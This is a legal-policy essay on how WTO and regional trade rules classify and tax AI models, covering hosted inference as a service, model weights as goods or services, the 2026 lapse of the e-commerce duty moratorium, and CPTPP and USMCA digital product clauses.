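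Fixing the terms at their original meaning would leave hosted AI models outside commitments made in 1994, when no one sold access to anything like Kimi K3. The Appellate Body instead held that the terms in China's schedule were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". Otherwise, two countries with identical entries would have different obligations depending on when they joined. "Data processing" is at least as generic as "distribution", so a 1994 commitment on data processing should cover hosted inference.

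Some countries have dealt with the uncertainty in their own trade agreements. In its agreement with Japan, Switzerland kept the right to limit new services in a list of categories, including CPC 8499, "other computer services" that no other code covers. It defined new services as those that suppliers don't currently deliver on the Swiss market. The list Zhang reproduces does not include group 843, data processing. A Japanese provider of hosted models would therefore want its service classified there, while the Swiss government would prefer 8499.

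#### The latest CPC revision

The UN has revised the CPC several times since 1991, but the newest version still has no category for AI. The UN Statistics Division's *Overview of the proposed main changes introduced in the revised CPC* (2023) explains that its experts considered adding one but decided against it because AI is becoming part of so many software products. They instead mentioned AI in the notes to existing categories, including those for hosted applications (83152) and online software (84392). A hosted model could therefore fit either of these two categories.

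Recent versions of the CPC have also reassigned codes. Code 843 now means online content, so a lawyer who looks up a 1994 commitment in the current version will find the wrong service. The new edition doesn't alter old commitments. Soprana thinks a tribunal might still consult a later version when it interprets an old entry, but W/120 itself hasn't changed since 1991.

### Three entries read against hosted AI

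In *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body found that the entry "Other Recreational Services (except sporting)" in the US schedule covers gambling, although the United States said that it had never meant to open its market to online betting and had always regulated remote gambling tightly. The schedule lists "None" for that entry under mode 1, meaning no limits on cross-border supply. A foreign company that sells a hosted model as an interactive game or a storytelling companion could argue that the same entry covers its service. A company that sells a general assistant that also tells stories could not, and would have to rely on the US commitment on computer services.

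In *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012), the United States argued that China's commitment on "All payment and money transmission services, including credit, charge and debit cards" covered the networks that process card payments. These networks authorise purchases, pass messages between banks and work out what each bank owes. China said that these functions were separate services, some of them data processing. The panel agreed that the parts could be services in their own right, but held that together they formed one "integrated service" classified under payments.

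By that logic, a fraud-detection model is part of a payment service when it runs inside a card network, but a computer service when it is sold to a Chinese bank on its own. The case also shows that winning on classification may bring little. The panel found that China had promised to let foreign payment companies set up in China, subject to conditions, but had not promised to let them supply the service from abroad, which is the promise a developer running its model from California needs.

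Hosted AI is not a wholesale trade service, but *EC – Bananas III* (1997) helps classify a wholesaler's use of it. The case involved the commitment by the European Communities (now the EU) to open "wholesale trade services". The panel held that sorting, storing and delivering goods are part of the wholesale service when they accompany the resale of those goods, but have separate CPC codes when a company supplies them as services in their own right. By the same reasoning, a wholesaler that forecasts banana sales with its own model is still supplying only a wholesale service, while a company that sells forecasts to wholesalers is supplying a different service.

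Many apps fall under several service categories. When the Trump administration tried to restrict TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that they were covered by American commitments on advertising, computer services, telecommunications, audiovisual services and entertainment. A complaining government has good reason to list every category that might apply and let the panel decide which ones do.

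### When a model gives legal or medical answers

Suppose a country has opened data processing in mode 1 but has made no commitment on medical services. Someone there photographs a mole and asks a foreign model whether it is cancerous. The country's commitment covers the sale if the provider is selling data processing, but the country is free to keep the provider out if it is selling a diagnosis. The provider cannot claim both classes for the same service, because the Appellate Body has held that the sectors are mutually exclusive.

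The argument for classifying inference as a computer service is that the provider does the same thing whatever the user asks. It runs one set of weights, charges by the token and doesn't choose the subject. It processes a question about a skin mole the same way as a request for a soup recipe, and supplying the recipe doesn't make it a restaurant business.

The case for a medical service starts with the CPC's method, which classifies outputs rather than how suppliers make them. Zhang argues that intended use is often the best clue to what a service is, so a mobile phone company that offers savings accounts is supplying a financial service. Under the CPC, a specific category also takes precedence over a general one, and "human health services" is more specific than "data processing". Soprana accordingly puts AI that reads medical images under health services (CPC 931) and AI that decides on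 loans under credit services (CPC 8113). The 2023 revision of the CPC supports this approach by putting automated investment advice under financial services.

Technological neutrality also supports classifying an AI model's diagnosis the same way as a doctor's, though less directly than people sometimes assume. The WTO cases concerned new ways of delivering a bet or a song, while a diagnostic model changes how the supplier produces the service, with no doctor involved. The principle could be read as covering only delivery, but the *US – Gambling* panel referred to the means by which a supplier may "supply" a service, and GATS defines supply to include production. The two diagnoses should therefore get the same classification, but that does not settle whether a government must treat them as equally good.

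People disagree about a service's intended use, and Zhang asks whether the producer's, the consumer's or the regulator's view should count. The three roughly agree for most services, but not for a general-purpose model. When a user wants a diagnosis from one, the provider thinks it is selling tokens, while the medical regulator sees unlicensed medical practice.

The distinction from *EC – Bananas III* gives the most workable answer. If medical or legal answers are incidental to a general subscription, they share its classification, as storage does when a wholesaler resells bananas. If a company sells them as a service in their own right, they belong with the profession:

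| What the company sells | Likely class |
|---|---|
| A general assistant that a user happens to ask about a contract | Computer service |
| Model access to a law firm, which uses it to prepare its own advice | Computer service from the developer; legal service from the firm |
| A product that reviews contracts for the public | Legal service |
| A product that reads skin photographs and reports the risk of cancer | Medical service |

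The Understanding supports this split because it separates a computer service from the service it enables. The table is also consistent with *China – Electronic Payment Services*, where the panel classified the service by what it consisted of, regardless of what the parties called it. A company therefore couldn't turn a diagnostic product into data processing by writing "not medical advice" under each answer.

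The line is easy to apply to specialised products but hard to apply when a general assistant has a health section that the company advertises to patients and includes in the ordinary subscription price. Under the CPC, a composite service is classified by the part that gives it its essential character. A product with so many uses may have no such part.

After losing the payments case, which it did not appeal, China made the broader objection to other members that if a panel absorbs every "necessary" component into a larger service, the separate sectors on which countries negotiated will disappear. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for card payments. As companies build models into banking, teaching and medicine, the integrated approach would move more AI out of computer services, where many countries made open promises, and into sectors where they were more careful. Zhang notes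 the opposite danger, that a government could say an integrated product is so distinct from its parts that no existing entry covers it.

Under the 2001 guidelines, opening one sector does not give anyone the right to supply other services that the sector needs. A country that has opened legal services but not computer services can therefore keep foreign developers from selling model access to law firms. Its power to stop a foreign law firm from using a model in the firm's own office abroad is much less clear, because the firm would be supplying only legal advice. A promise to admit foreign lawyers also wouldn't be worth much if the government could dictate their tools.

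### Is a weights licence itself a service?

A developer that sells weights normally sells permission to use them, which may be a service, but the classification of the whole transaction depends on what the contract includes.

Some parts of a model licensing deal are plainly services, because the developer does work on request, such as fine-tuning the model, training the client's staff or fixing faults. The United Nations' *Provisional Central Product Classification* has codes for most of this work in division 84, which covers computer services. Permission to use the model, on its own, is harder to classify. The same classification puts "Intangible assets", including copyrights and patents, in division 89. W/120 includes part of that division, listing franchising (code 8929) under distribution services, but it has no separate entry for copyright licences.

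Being listed in sections 5 to 9 of the CPC does not make something a service. The heading for those sections is "non-transportable goods and services", and they include land and finished buildings. Listing a copyright near accountancy therefore doesn't mean that the two are the same kind of thing.

A better argument is that licensing weights resembles leasing equipment. W/120 lists the rental of machinery without an operator as a business service, although the machine is a good. A company that pays each year to use a set of weights, and must delete them when the contract ends, is in much the same position as one that rents a crane. A time-limited licence could therefore be a service even if the weights are goods.

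The comparison with renting doesn't fit every licence. A customer who pays once for perpetual use has something closer to a purchase. Someone who downloads Moonshot's K3 for free has no deadline for returning the files and may never deal with Moonshot again. It is hard to call this a service, because in most cases Moonshot does nothing for the person after the download.

### Products that are neither goods nor services

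The difficulty may lie in having only two categories, goods and services. The UN's statisticians once took this view, and CPC version 2.1, from 2015, treated products that consist essentially of information as neither. International accounting standards include a similar category, "knowledge-capturing products", which covers films, music and computer programs. People can own, store and repeatedly use these products, as they can goods, but the industries that produce them resemble service industries.

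Weights fit the description almost perfectly, but hosted access fits badly because the customer has to go back to the provider for each answer. The category would therefore at least separate the two main ways of selling a model.

The 2023 revision of the CPC kept the description but dropped the third category. Its drafters said they wanted to clarify what these products are like, and that everything in the classification is still a good or a service. The change is weak evidence about trade law because the CPC is a statistical tool, but it removes the most official support for a third category.

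The WTO has a more practical reason to resist a third category, which is that neither GATT nor GATS would cover it. If weights fell into that category, a government could ban one country's weights and admit another's without breaking the most-favoured-nation rule of either agreement. Only the agreement on intellectual property would be left, and it deals with the protection of rights rather than access to markets. The negotiators of 1994 are unlikely to have intended that result, though some governments may like it. Some members have taken a milder position, recorded in the UN Statistics Division's 2015 list. They thought that because GATT applies to content on a disc, members shouldn't discuss the online version only as a service. Later trade agreements have avoided the question by using a separate category, the digital product.

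### One measure under two agreements

Tribunals have been more willing to apply both GATT and GATS than to apply neither. In *Canada – Periodicals* (1997), Canada had imposed an 80% tax on the value of advertisements in "split-run" magazines. These were foreign magazines that reused most of their articles in a Canadian edition with Canadian advertisements. Canada argued that GATT did not apply because the tax concerned advertising services, where it had made no relevant commitment. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that articles and advertisements may both have features of services but together make a magazine, which is a physical product. It added that GATS had not reduced the scope of GATT.

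A government might tax each imported robot according to what its owner spends on a foreign hosted model. The size of the tax would depend on spending on a service, but the tax would still fall on the robot, so GATT would apply to it.

*EC – Bananas III* concerned European rules on licences to import bananas, which affected both the fruit and the foreign companies that distributed it. The Appellate Body held that some measures concern only goods, some only services, and some a service supplied together with a good. Both agreements can apply to measures of the last kind, with GATT covering the treatment of the goods and GATS the treatment of the service or its suppliers.

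A foreign-owned data centre is the clearest AI example of how one measure can be challenged under both GATT and GATS. Suppose a government orders that local data centres may run only models developed at home. If customs officers turn back a drive containing a foreign developer's weights under the order, the developer's government can complain under GATT. If the order also closes the developer's local subsidiary, that government can bring a separate complaint under GATS, provided that the country opened the relevant sector in mode 3 (commercial presence). It can bring both complaints without first proving that a model is a good or a service.

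## Weights as electronic transmissions

From May 1998 until March 2026, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". The promise applied whether the transmission was a good or a service, so governments had little need to settle that question while it lasted. They also did not settle what "electronic transmissions" meant.

### The 1998 wording

In the *Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce* (1998), adopted in Geneva on 20 May, ministers promised that WTO members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". The promise was without prejudice to members' rights and obligations under the WTO agreements. Any extension required consensus, so a single member could end the commitment by objecting to an extension.

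The wording echoes a joint statement by the United States and Japan, printed in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1998), in which the two governments adopted a "standstill" on such duties. That origin helps explain the missing definition, because no country was charging these duties and so none had to specify what was exempt. Ministers also expected to return to the subject, since the same Declaration ordered a work programme on electronic commerce.

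The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, adopted the work programme in September 1998. The programme defined electronic commerce but not electronic transmissions. The General Council asked the councils for goods and for services to examine classification and kept the question of customs duties for itself. Agreement became harder as more trade moved online, because each possible definition would have reduced some members' revenue or freedom to regulate.

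The promise was also weaker than a treaty. Ministers adopted it outside the agreements that WTO tribunals enforce, so no member could have brought a case solely because another had broken it (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). It had lapsed twice before, after the failed conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003. Members revived it both times, since the disputes at those conferences were about other issues.

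### Signal, content and services

Governments disagreed about whether the promise covered only the signal that carries data or also the content. Those that included content disagreed about whether content meant only things like downloaded films and software, or services as well.

Indonesia argued that the moratorium on customs duties should cover only the transmission itself, not its content, according to ERIA's *Rethinking ASEAN's Approach to a Moratorium*. Under this view, a government could charge duty on a downloaded program but not on the transmission that delivered it.

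In a 2020 joint paper, India and South Africa referred to Indonesia's position and set out an intermediate reading based on digitised goods, meaning products once sold in physical form. They listed five groups: films, printed matter, video games, software, and sound and music. Services delivered online fall outside this reading and depend on each country's GATS schedule.

The broadest reading of "electronic transmissions" covers the signal and everything in it. Australia, Canada, Chile, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and several others defended this reading in 2023, and the United States wrote it into its proposal for the 2026 conference. American officials had long understood the phrase this way. In 2000, Marantis and McHale, in *The Internet and Customs Duties*, described electronic transmissions as the data streams that make up products and services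 online. The EU also argued that transmissions can be services, and that customs duties don't apply to services.

While the promise was in force, each reading gave a different answer for AI models:

| Test case | Signal only | Digitised goods | Signal and all content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shipped on a drive | Not covered; ordinary customs rules | Not covered; ordinary customs rules | Not covered; ordinary customs rules |
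| Weights downloaded across a border | Duty on the weights allowed | No duty, if weights count as software | No duty |
| A question sent to a model hosted abroad | Duty on the answer allowed | Not covered; GATS applies | No duty |
| Weights installed in a foreign data centre | Duty allowed when the file arrives by cable | No duty on that file, if weights count as software | No duty on that file |

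In the data centre case, the answers to local customers never cross a border, so none of the readings affects them.

Supporters of the broad reading argue that a promise covering only the signal would be almost worthless, since the value of a download lies in its content. The 1998 wording also supports their reading, because members promised to continue their practice, which at the time was to charge nothing on downloaded content. Indonesia could answer that there was very little content to charge for in 1998, so the practice shows little about later products. It could also point out that customs law already separates carrier from content under Decision 4.1, although that decision taxes the carrier and leaves the content untaxed.

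The digitised-goods reading is the hardest to apply to weights. Companies sold boxed software for decades before they sold downloads, but there was never a comparable trade in boxed language models. Weights therefore fall outside this reading if it covers only products that used to be physical, but they fall within it, along with almost any other file, if it covers anything a seller could put on a disc.

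### The lapse in Yaoundé

In 2022 India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and South Africa threatened to block renewal of the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Ministers renewed it in the last days of their conference and, for the first time, set an expiry date. In 2024 they renewed it again, until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came earlier.

That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in the last week of March 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors wanted a permanent moratorium covering both signal and content. Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries each proposed extending the moratorium to the following conference, again without a definition. During the week the United States changed its proposal to a fixed term. Bloomberg's *WTO Members Debate Five-Year Extension of E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reported a draft that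 ran until 30 June 2031, and a later version ended on 31 December 2030.

The conference closed on 30 March without agreement. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to the extension to the end of 2030, and Brazil and Turkey blocked it. According to *WTO MC14* (2026), from the Indian magazine Down To Earth, Washington kept the talks blocked by refusing a short renewal.

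Both accounts can be true, because the WTO decides by consensus and each side could block the other's proposal. But Brazil was offering roughly what members had agreed at previous conferences. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained in the same press release that the WTO could not extend the moratorium "for longer than two years", which suggests that a two-year renewal was available.

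The two sides ended up close on how long the extension should last. The Jakarta Post's *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal over e-commerce duties* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Brazilian offer of four years with a review halfway. The US version ran for nearly five years, with a review after four. A Brazilian diplomat defended the shorter term by saying that nobody could predict what electronic commerce would be in four or five years. Down To Earth adds that Brazil had tied the issue to progress on agriculture, so the length of the extension may not have been the only obstacle.

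Turkey objected to the moratorium's unclear scope as well as the length of the proposed extension. In a paper reported in April by Kanth (2026) in *WTO*, Turkey said it had accepted two more years and would have accepted a longer extension if members had clarified the scope and definition of "electronic transmissions". It wanted to keep its rights and obligations under GATS. The failure to define the 1998 phrase therefore contributed directly to the moratorium's lapse.

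### Geneva since March

At the General Council in May, Turkey announced that it would no longer block a temporary extension of the moratorium. Brazil still opposed a four-year extension, according to The Nation Thailand. In July the chair announced that consultations would restart after the summer, which the EU welcomed in the EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026). The Council met again on 5 and 6 October, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported no decision on the moratorium. There was no known renewal by early December.

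A group led by the United States promised to continue not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions between its members from 8 May. It had 23 members that month and 25 by September, after the EU and Honduras joined. Kanth quotes the group's definition in a September report, under which an electronic transmission "includes the content of the transmission". Between members, weights sent electronically and answers from a hosted model are both free of customs duty. China, India, Brazil and Canada are not in the group.

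A separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce with 67 participants contains a similar promise, but members are still arguing about its place in the WTO. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that at the October meeting the United States criticised the Director-General for agreeing to be the agreement's depositary (the official who holds a treaty's documents), while the EU defended her.

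Digital Policy Alert's *Termination of WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions after MC13* (2026) notes that, now the moratorium has lapsed, each government can decide whether to charge these duties, subject to its other commitments. No country is known to have begun charging them. Jose expected this because practical difficulties had probably done more than the moratorium to prevent duties.

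### How much revenue is at stake

Governments that want the right to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions mainly cite the revenue they lose on products that used to arrive on dutiable discs.

The most quoted estimate comes from a 2022 study for UNCTAD by the economist Rashmi Banga. *WTO & E-commerce Moratorium* (Srishti, Mukherjee and Banerjee, 2026) reports that the study put developing countries' loss at nearly $25 billion a year. According to two Indonesian revenue officials, whose paper Kanth summarised in April, part of Banga's method was to take 49 tariff codes for goods that sellers can digitise and project the world's online imports of them, from $204 billion in 2020 to $365 billion in 2025.

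The officials attribute the projection to growth of 8% a year, but at that rate $204 billion would grow to only about $300 billion in five years. Reaching $365 billion takes more than 12% a year. The revenue figure of $25 billion also looks high relative to the trade figure. It is about 7% of $365 billion, but that total covers the whole world's imports. If developing countries bought a third of them, they would need an average duty of about 20% to raise $25 billion, even if their customers kept buying as much as before.

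Economists at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and at the European Centre for International Political Economy started from different assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion. In Jose's summary, this side of the debate expects the duties to raise little revenue, thinks consumption taxes raise money more efficiently, and expects the damage from higher prices to outweigh the gain. Much software is a tool for other businesses, so a duty on it raises costs across the economy and can reduce what the government collects from other taxes.

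Suppose a country imports $100 million of software a year and introduces a 10% duty. If nobody changes their behaviour, it collects $10 million. If buyers cut their purchases by a quarter, it collects $7.5 million. If the extra cost also lowers local firms' profits by $10 million and the tax on profits is 25%, the government loses $2.5 million in profit tax, leaving $5 million before collection costs. Most of the dispute is about how large these effects would be.

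India's interests have changed. It cited the UNCTAD figure among its reasons for caution, but it is also the fourth-largest exporter of digitally delivered services, with about $328 billion in 2025, so retaliatory duties could hurt it. At Yaoundé it accepted an extension to 2030.

None of these figures measures trade in AI models. The 49 codes describe goods that were once sold in physical form, which subscriptions to hosted models never were. A duty on AI could therefore raise money that the UNCTAD estimate leaves out. A duty set as a percentage of the price would raise nothing from weights that developers give away. The argument about costs to business applies especially to models that companies build into their own products.

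### Indonesia's tariff lines

Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have put electronically delivered goods into its customs tariff. In 2018 it created heading 99.01 for software and other digital goods sent electronically, and set the duty at zero. It argued that this complied with the moratorium because the heading covered the content and not the transmission.

Indonesia also requires importers of digital goods to file a customs declaration with a minimum set of details, under Finance Ministry Regulation 190 of 2022. The two officials report that the regulation exempts digital goods from some of the rules for physical imports, and that the number of declarations has risen significantly since it took effect in January 2023. They list the government's aims as better statistics, fairer competition, support for small firms, certainty for business and an assessment of the risks of digital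 goods.

If officials counted weights as software or another digital good, an Indonesian bank that downloaded a foreign developer's weights would presumably have declared them under this heading and paid no duty. The system relies on importers to report purchases that customs officers don't see, which is workable for a bank with accounts that auditors can check, but much less so for a student who downloads K3. The rise in declarations doesn't show what share of downloads they cover. Importers had little reason to hide a purchase while the rate was zero, but a duty above zero would give them one.

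Indonesia may eliminate its tariff lines for intangible products before ever applying a positive rate. In a July 2025 framework with the United States, it committed to eliminate the lines and suspend the import declarations. ISID (2026) reports that Indonesia, for years one of the main opponents of the moratorium, also agreed to make it permanent.

### What a duty on a model would need

Customs law already specifies when duty is due on an imported drive, on what value, at which country's rate and from whom. A government that wanted to charge duty on a model sent electronically would have to set rules for each of these. For example, a 10% duty might be applied to a company that pays $100,000 once to download a developer's weights, a customer who pays $20 a month for a hosted assistant, or someone who downloads K3 for free.

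| | Paid weights, $100,000 | Subscription, $20 a month | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable event | A complete copy arrives in the country | The monthly payment | A complete copy arrives in the country |
| Value | The price | The price, less any part of the service supplied locally | Nothing, unless the law invents a value |
| Origin | Where the developer trained the model, or where it is based | The provider's country, or the server's | The same choice as for paid weights |
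| Collector | The buyer, through a declaration | The provider or a card company | Nobody obvious |
| Duty at 10% | $10,000 | $2 a month | Nothing |

#### The taxable event

The sensible moment to treat weights as imported is when a complete copy exists on a machine inside the country. A buyer can avoid importing them by keeping the copy on a rented server abroad and sending questions there, so only the answers enter the country. A buyer could also copy the files from someone in the country who already has them.

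A subscription has no natural moment at which to charge duty. Each answer is a separate transmission, and the duty on a six-cent K3 answer would be about half a cent. No customs office could process such entries one by one. The law would have to apply the duty to the monthly payment, which the customer owes even in a month when they ask no questions. Such a charge is hard to distinguish from an ordinary consumption tax. Jose raises the same doubt about whether governments can impose these duties at the border.

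#### The value

The $100,000 licence is easy to value because it has one price. A licence with monthly fees would raise the valuation problems that importers of licensed software already face. The $20 subscription also has a price, but the provider may answer some questions from a data centre in the customer's own country. If half the month's answers come from there, a careful customs authority would charge duty on $10 and collect $1, but it would need the provider's records to work out that share.

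A percentage duty on free weights raises nothing, but a government could instead charge by size. At ten cents a gigabyte, the duty on K3's 1.56 terabytes would be $156, while the duty on a 16-kilobyte answer from a hosted model would be less than two ten-thousandths of a cent. People who download weights would therefore pay the duty, and users of hosted models would pay almost nothing. Such a duty would also look very much like a charge on the transmission itself, and even Indonesia accepted that the moratorium ruled out such charges.

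#### The origin

Origin matters once a country charges duties on imports from some trading partners but not others. The members of the May group promised to charge nothing "among ourselves". Malaysia belongs to the group and China does not, so if a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, a customs authority would have to decide whether the weights are Malaysian or Chinese. The weights would enter Japan duty-free under the group's promise if origin depends on where the model was trained, but the promise would not cover them if it depends on the developer's nationality.

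Open weights also complicate origin because anyone may train them further. A Japanese firm can fine-tune K3 and sell the result, so officials would need a rule for how much further training makes the model Japanese. The location of the server that sends the file is the easiest thing to identify, but it is the worst test of origin because a seller can copy the file to a server in a favoured country within an afternoon.

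#### The collector

Indonesia relied on importers, which may be adequate for large companies. For subscriptions, the obvious collector is the provider, which already bills the customer and could add $2. But a foreign provider would have to register with the tax authorities of each country that charged the duty. Card companies could collect it instead, although they see only the payment, not which model the customer used or where it ran. Free downloads involve no payment to which either could add the duty.

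One common argument for customs duties is weaker for hosted models. Jose reports that many developing countries lack strong tax systems and would prefer to charge customs duties, because collecting at the border is easier for them. A hosted model doesn't pass through a border post, so the government would depend on the foreign provider whether it charged a customs duty or a consumption tax on the subscription. Both would require much the same registration.

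### Goods or services after the lapse

Since the lapse, a government that wants to charge has to look at its other commitments, and these differ between GATT and GATS.

Under GATT, a member may charge customs duty on an imported good up to the ceiling in its tariff schedule. The duty applies only to foreign products, which is normal for a tariff and breaks no rule. So if downloaded weights are a good with a ceiling of 15%, the $10,000 duty on the paid download is lawful, and the government could raise it to $15,000.

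It is much less clear which ceiling applies, because no tariff heading covers software as such. A government might argue that weights sent by cable have no heading and therefore no ceiling. Its trading partners would answer that the ceiling for recorded media applies, which is usually zero in countries that joined the Information Technology Agreement. The partners have the stronger argument if the government calls weights goods because the method of delivery makes no difference, since downloaded weights should then face the same ceiling as weights shipped on a drive.

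GATS has no tariff ceilings, but national treatment applies in the sectors that a country has opened. Suppose a country has committed to full national treatment for data processing from abroad, and a panel classifies hosted inference as data processing. Charging $2 on a foreign provider's $20 subscription but nothing on a local rival's would then breach that commitment. If the country has made no commitment on data processing, it can charge $2 or $10. A customs duty that would be routine for a good can therefore be unlawful for a service, and the result may differ between two countries with identical laws because their commitments differ.

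Most-favoured-nation treatment limits discrimination between foreign countries for both goods and services. If Japan charged duty on Chinese models while exempting American ones under the May promise, China could complain under GATT for weights that count as goods, or under GATS for hosted access. Japan would then need an exception that allows the different treatment. The group's promise is legally safest if its members charge no duty to anyone.

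Some governments fear that a broad no-duty promise would widen their GATS commitments. Jose describes a worry that others could treat the promise as a commitment to admit digitally delivered services. India, Turkey and South Africa have all raised concerns about the liberalising effect of a permanent moratorium. The 1998 text gives this fear little support, since ministers expressly reserved members' existing rights and promised only not to charge customs duties. A country that had never opened its computer services market could have banned a foreign chatbot throughout the moratorium without breaking that promise.

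Calling the charge an internal tax would not free a government from these rules. Jose mentions the possibility that a duty on transmissions would in practice be an internal tax outside WTO disciplines, but those disciplines can cover internal taxes too. The Appellate Body applied GATT to Canada's tax on magazine advertising, and national treatment under GATS can apply to a tax that falls only on foreign suppliers in an open sector. A government can still tax local and foreign providers alike, which the moratorium never prevented, as Marantis and McHale pointed out in 2000. A 10% consumption tax on every AI subscription raises the same $2 from the foreign provider's customer but gives local companies no protection.

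## Digital products in trade agreements

Many governments wanted rules for trade in software, films and music before they could agree on whether a download is a good or a service. Some of them signed trade agreements outside the WTO that created a separate category, the digital product, and left that question open. The best-known are the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose 12 members include Japan, Canada and Vietnam, and the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA).

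### The definition

The CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter, reproduced on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal as *Electronic Commerce*, lists computer programs, text, video, images and sound recordings as digital products, and adds any "other product" that meets the same three conditions. The product must be in digital form, its maker must have produced it "for commercial sale or distribution", and it must be possible to send it electronically. The USMCA definition, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), is almost identical. Both agreements include a footnote stating that the definition does not reflect any government's view on whether digital products are goods or services.

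Weights meet two of the conditions because they are digital files and can be sent over the internet. They do not have to be a computer program to qualify, because the definition also covers any "other product".

The commercial condition excludes weights that a bank trains for its own use. On a literal reading, it also excludes the weights of a closed model that the developer never releases, because the developer sells only the model's answers. Weights that a developer licenses to customers clearly meet the condition, because the developer produced them for sale. Moonshot gives K3 away, but K3 should also qualify because Moonshot distributes the weights to the public and reserves the right to negotiate terms with large hosts. A university that releases a small model for other researchers has a weaker claim, because "commercial" may apply to distribution as well as to sale.

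A hosted model's answers are hard to classify. An answer is text, which the definition of a digital product lists by name, and the provider charges for it and sends it electronically. But the provider computes each answer for one customer on request, while most of the other listed items are made once and sold many times. Counting answers as digital products would also bring in a lawyer's emailed opinion and much of the rest of the services trade.

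Another USMCA term, "interactive computer service", fits hosted access better. It means a system or service that gives multiple users electronic access to a server, as a hosted model does. But the term matters only for a clause on legal liability, which protects such services from being treated as the source of other people's content. The clause does not protect suppliers that created the information themselves, and a model's provider arguably creates the model's answers.

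Under both agreements, a measure that affects a service delivered electronically is also subject to the chapters on services, investment and finance, including their exceptions. A government that wants to restrict hosted models therefore still has a reason to classify them as services.

### Clauses that ban duties

The USMCA bans customs duties, fees and other charges on importing or exporting digital products transmitted electronically. The CPTPP clause bans only customs duties, but it covers "electronic transmissions, including content transmitted electronically", not just digital products. An answer from a hosted model is therefore free of customs duty under the CPTPP whether or not it is a digital product, but under the USMCA only if it is one. A charge of ten cents per gigabyte on downloaded weights would breach the USMCA whatever the government called it, while a CPTPP government could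 try to argue that the charge was a fee and not a customs duty.

Both clauses apply only to transfers between "a person of one Party and a person of another Party", and a company counts as a person. If a Canadian developer sends weights to its Japanese subsidiary, the CPTPP clause covers the transfer. If the developer rents rack space in Japan and sends the weights to itself, there is no second person, so the clause doesn't literally apply. There would also be no sale price on which to charge a duty.

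| Test case | Are the weights or answers a digital product? | CPTPP ban on duties | USMCA ban on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shipped on a drive | Yes, if the developer sells or distributes them | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Weights downloaded across a border | Yes, on the same condition | Applies | Applies if they are a digital product |
| A question sent to a model hosted abroad | Arguable | Applies to the answer | Applies if the answer is a digital product |
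| Weights installed in a foreign data centre | Doubtful if the developer never lets anyone else have them | Applies if they go by cable to a separate local company | Applies on the same condition, if they are a digital product |

The drive falls outside both bans because it isn't sent electronically. Older agreements dealt with drives directly. One, published by the International Trade Administration (2023), defines digital products to include those "fixed on a carrier medium", such as a floppy disk. In *Understanding the potential scope, definition and impact of the WTO e-commerce Moratorium*, a paper for the OECD, Andrenelli and Lopez Gonzalez (2023) found that early agreements tended to require customs officers to value the carrier alone, a method that Decision 4.1 only permits.

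The same paper found a ban on duties in 100 of the 105 trade agreements with an e-commerce chapter signed by 2022. By then, 102 countries had accepted at least one such ban, including 15 lower-middle-income countries but no low-income ones. India, which questioned whether the WTO moratorium covered content, had promised Singapore in 2005 not to charge duties on digital products. No agreement limits its ban to the carrying signal, which is how Indonesia wanted the WTO moratorium to be read, and since about 2015 a growing number have stated that the ban covers content.

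The EU's agreements take a different approach. Its 2008 agreement with a group of Caribbean states classes electronic deliveries as services, which cannot be subject to customs duties. When the EU has negotiated with countries that prefer the term "digital products", the two sides have usually agreed on a neutral term. The EU's agreement with Canada (Global Affairs Canada, *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*) uses the familiar list of programs, text, video and so on to define a "delivery". A hosted model's answer fits that term better than "product".

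Most of these bans survived the lapse of the moratorium, since only 12 of the 100 are linked to the WTO's work on electronic commerce. The most important of those 12 is in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which includes China, Japan and South Korea. Its members promise to maintain their practice of not charging duties, but each may adjust that practice in line with further outcomes "in the WTO Ministerial Decisions". Ministers made no decision on the moratorium in March 2026. Japan could argue that the end of the moratorium is itself an outcome, and China could reply that a failure to decide is not a decision. China's reading fits the words better, so a customer in Japan should still be able to buy K3's weights from Moonshot without paying customs duty.

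### Clauses that ban discrimination

Both agreements also prohibit members from treating digital products from another member less favourably than "other like digital products". For a foreign developer, this can matter more than a ban on duties because it applies to sales bans, licensing rules and other restrictions. Unlike national treatment under GATS, this obligation doesn't depend on which sectors a country has opened. A government that wants to keep a discriminatory law must rely on an exception or have listed the law in advance.

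A model can qualify based on where it was produced or published, where it first went on sale, or the nationality of its developer or owner. These alternatives avoid much of the difficulty customs officers would have in determining a model's origin, but they produce some odd results. If Japan banned K3, China could not complain under the clause because it is not a CPTPP member. But if a Vietnamese company fine-tuned K3 and sold the new version, that version would have a Vietnamese developer, and Vietnam could complain if Japan banned it while admitting like models from elsewhere. On the literal wording, a Chinese developer could even gain protection by first launching a model commercially in Singapore, although Singapore's government would have to bring the case.

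A footnote in each agreement allows products from countries outside the agreement to serve as comparators. If Canada admitted K3 but blocked a like American model, the United States could rely on the better treatment of K3. The clause would not protect Moonshot if Canada blocked K3 and admitted the American model.

Much would depend on which models are "like" each other, and neither chapter provides a test. Two chatbots with similar abilities and prices probably are. A government could argue that a model able to break into computer networks is not like one that can't, or that weights anyone can alter are not like a model accessed through an API. A restriction based on what a model can do would therefore be easier to defend than one based on its developer's nationality.

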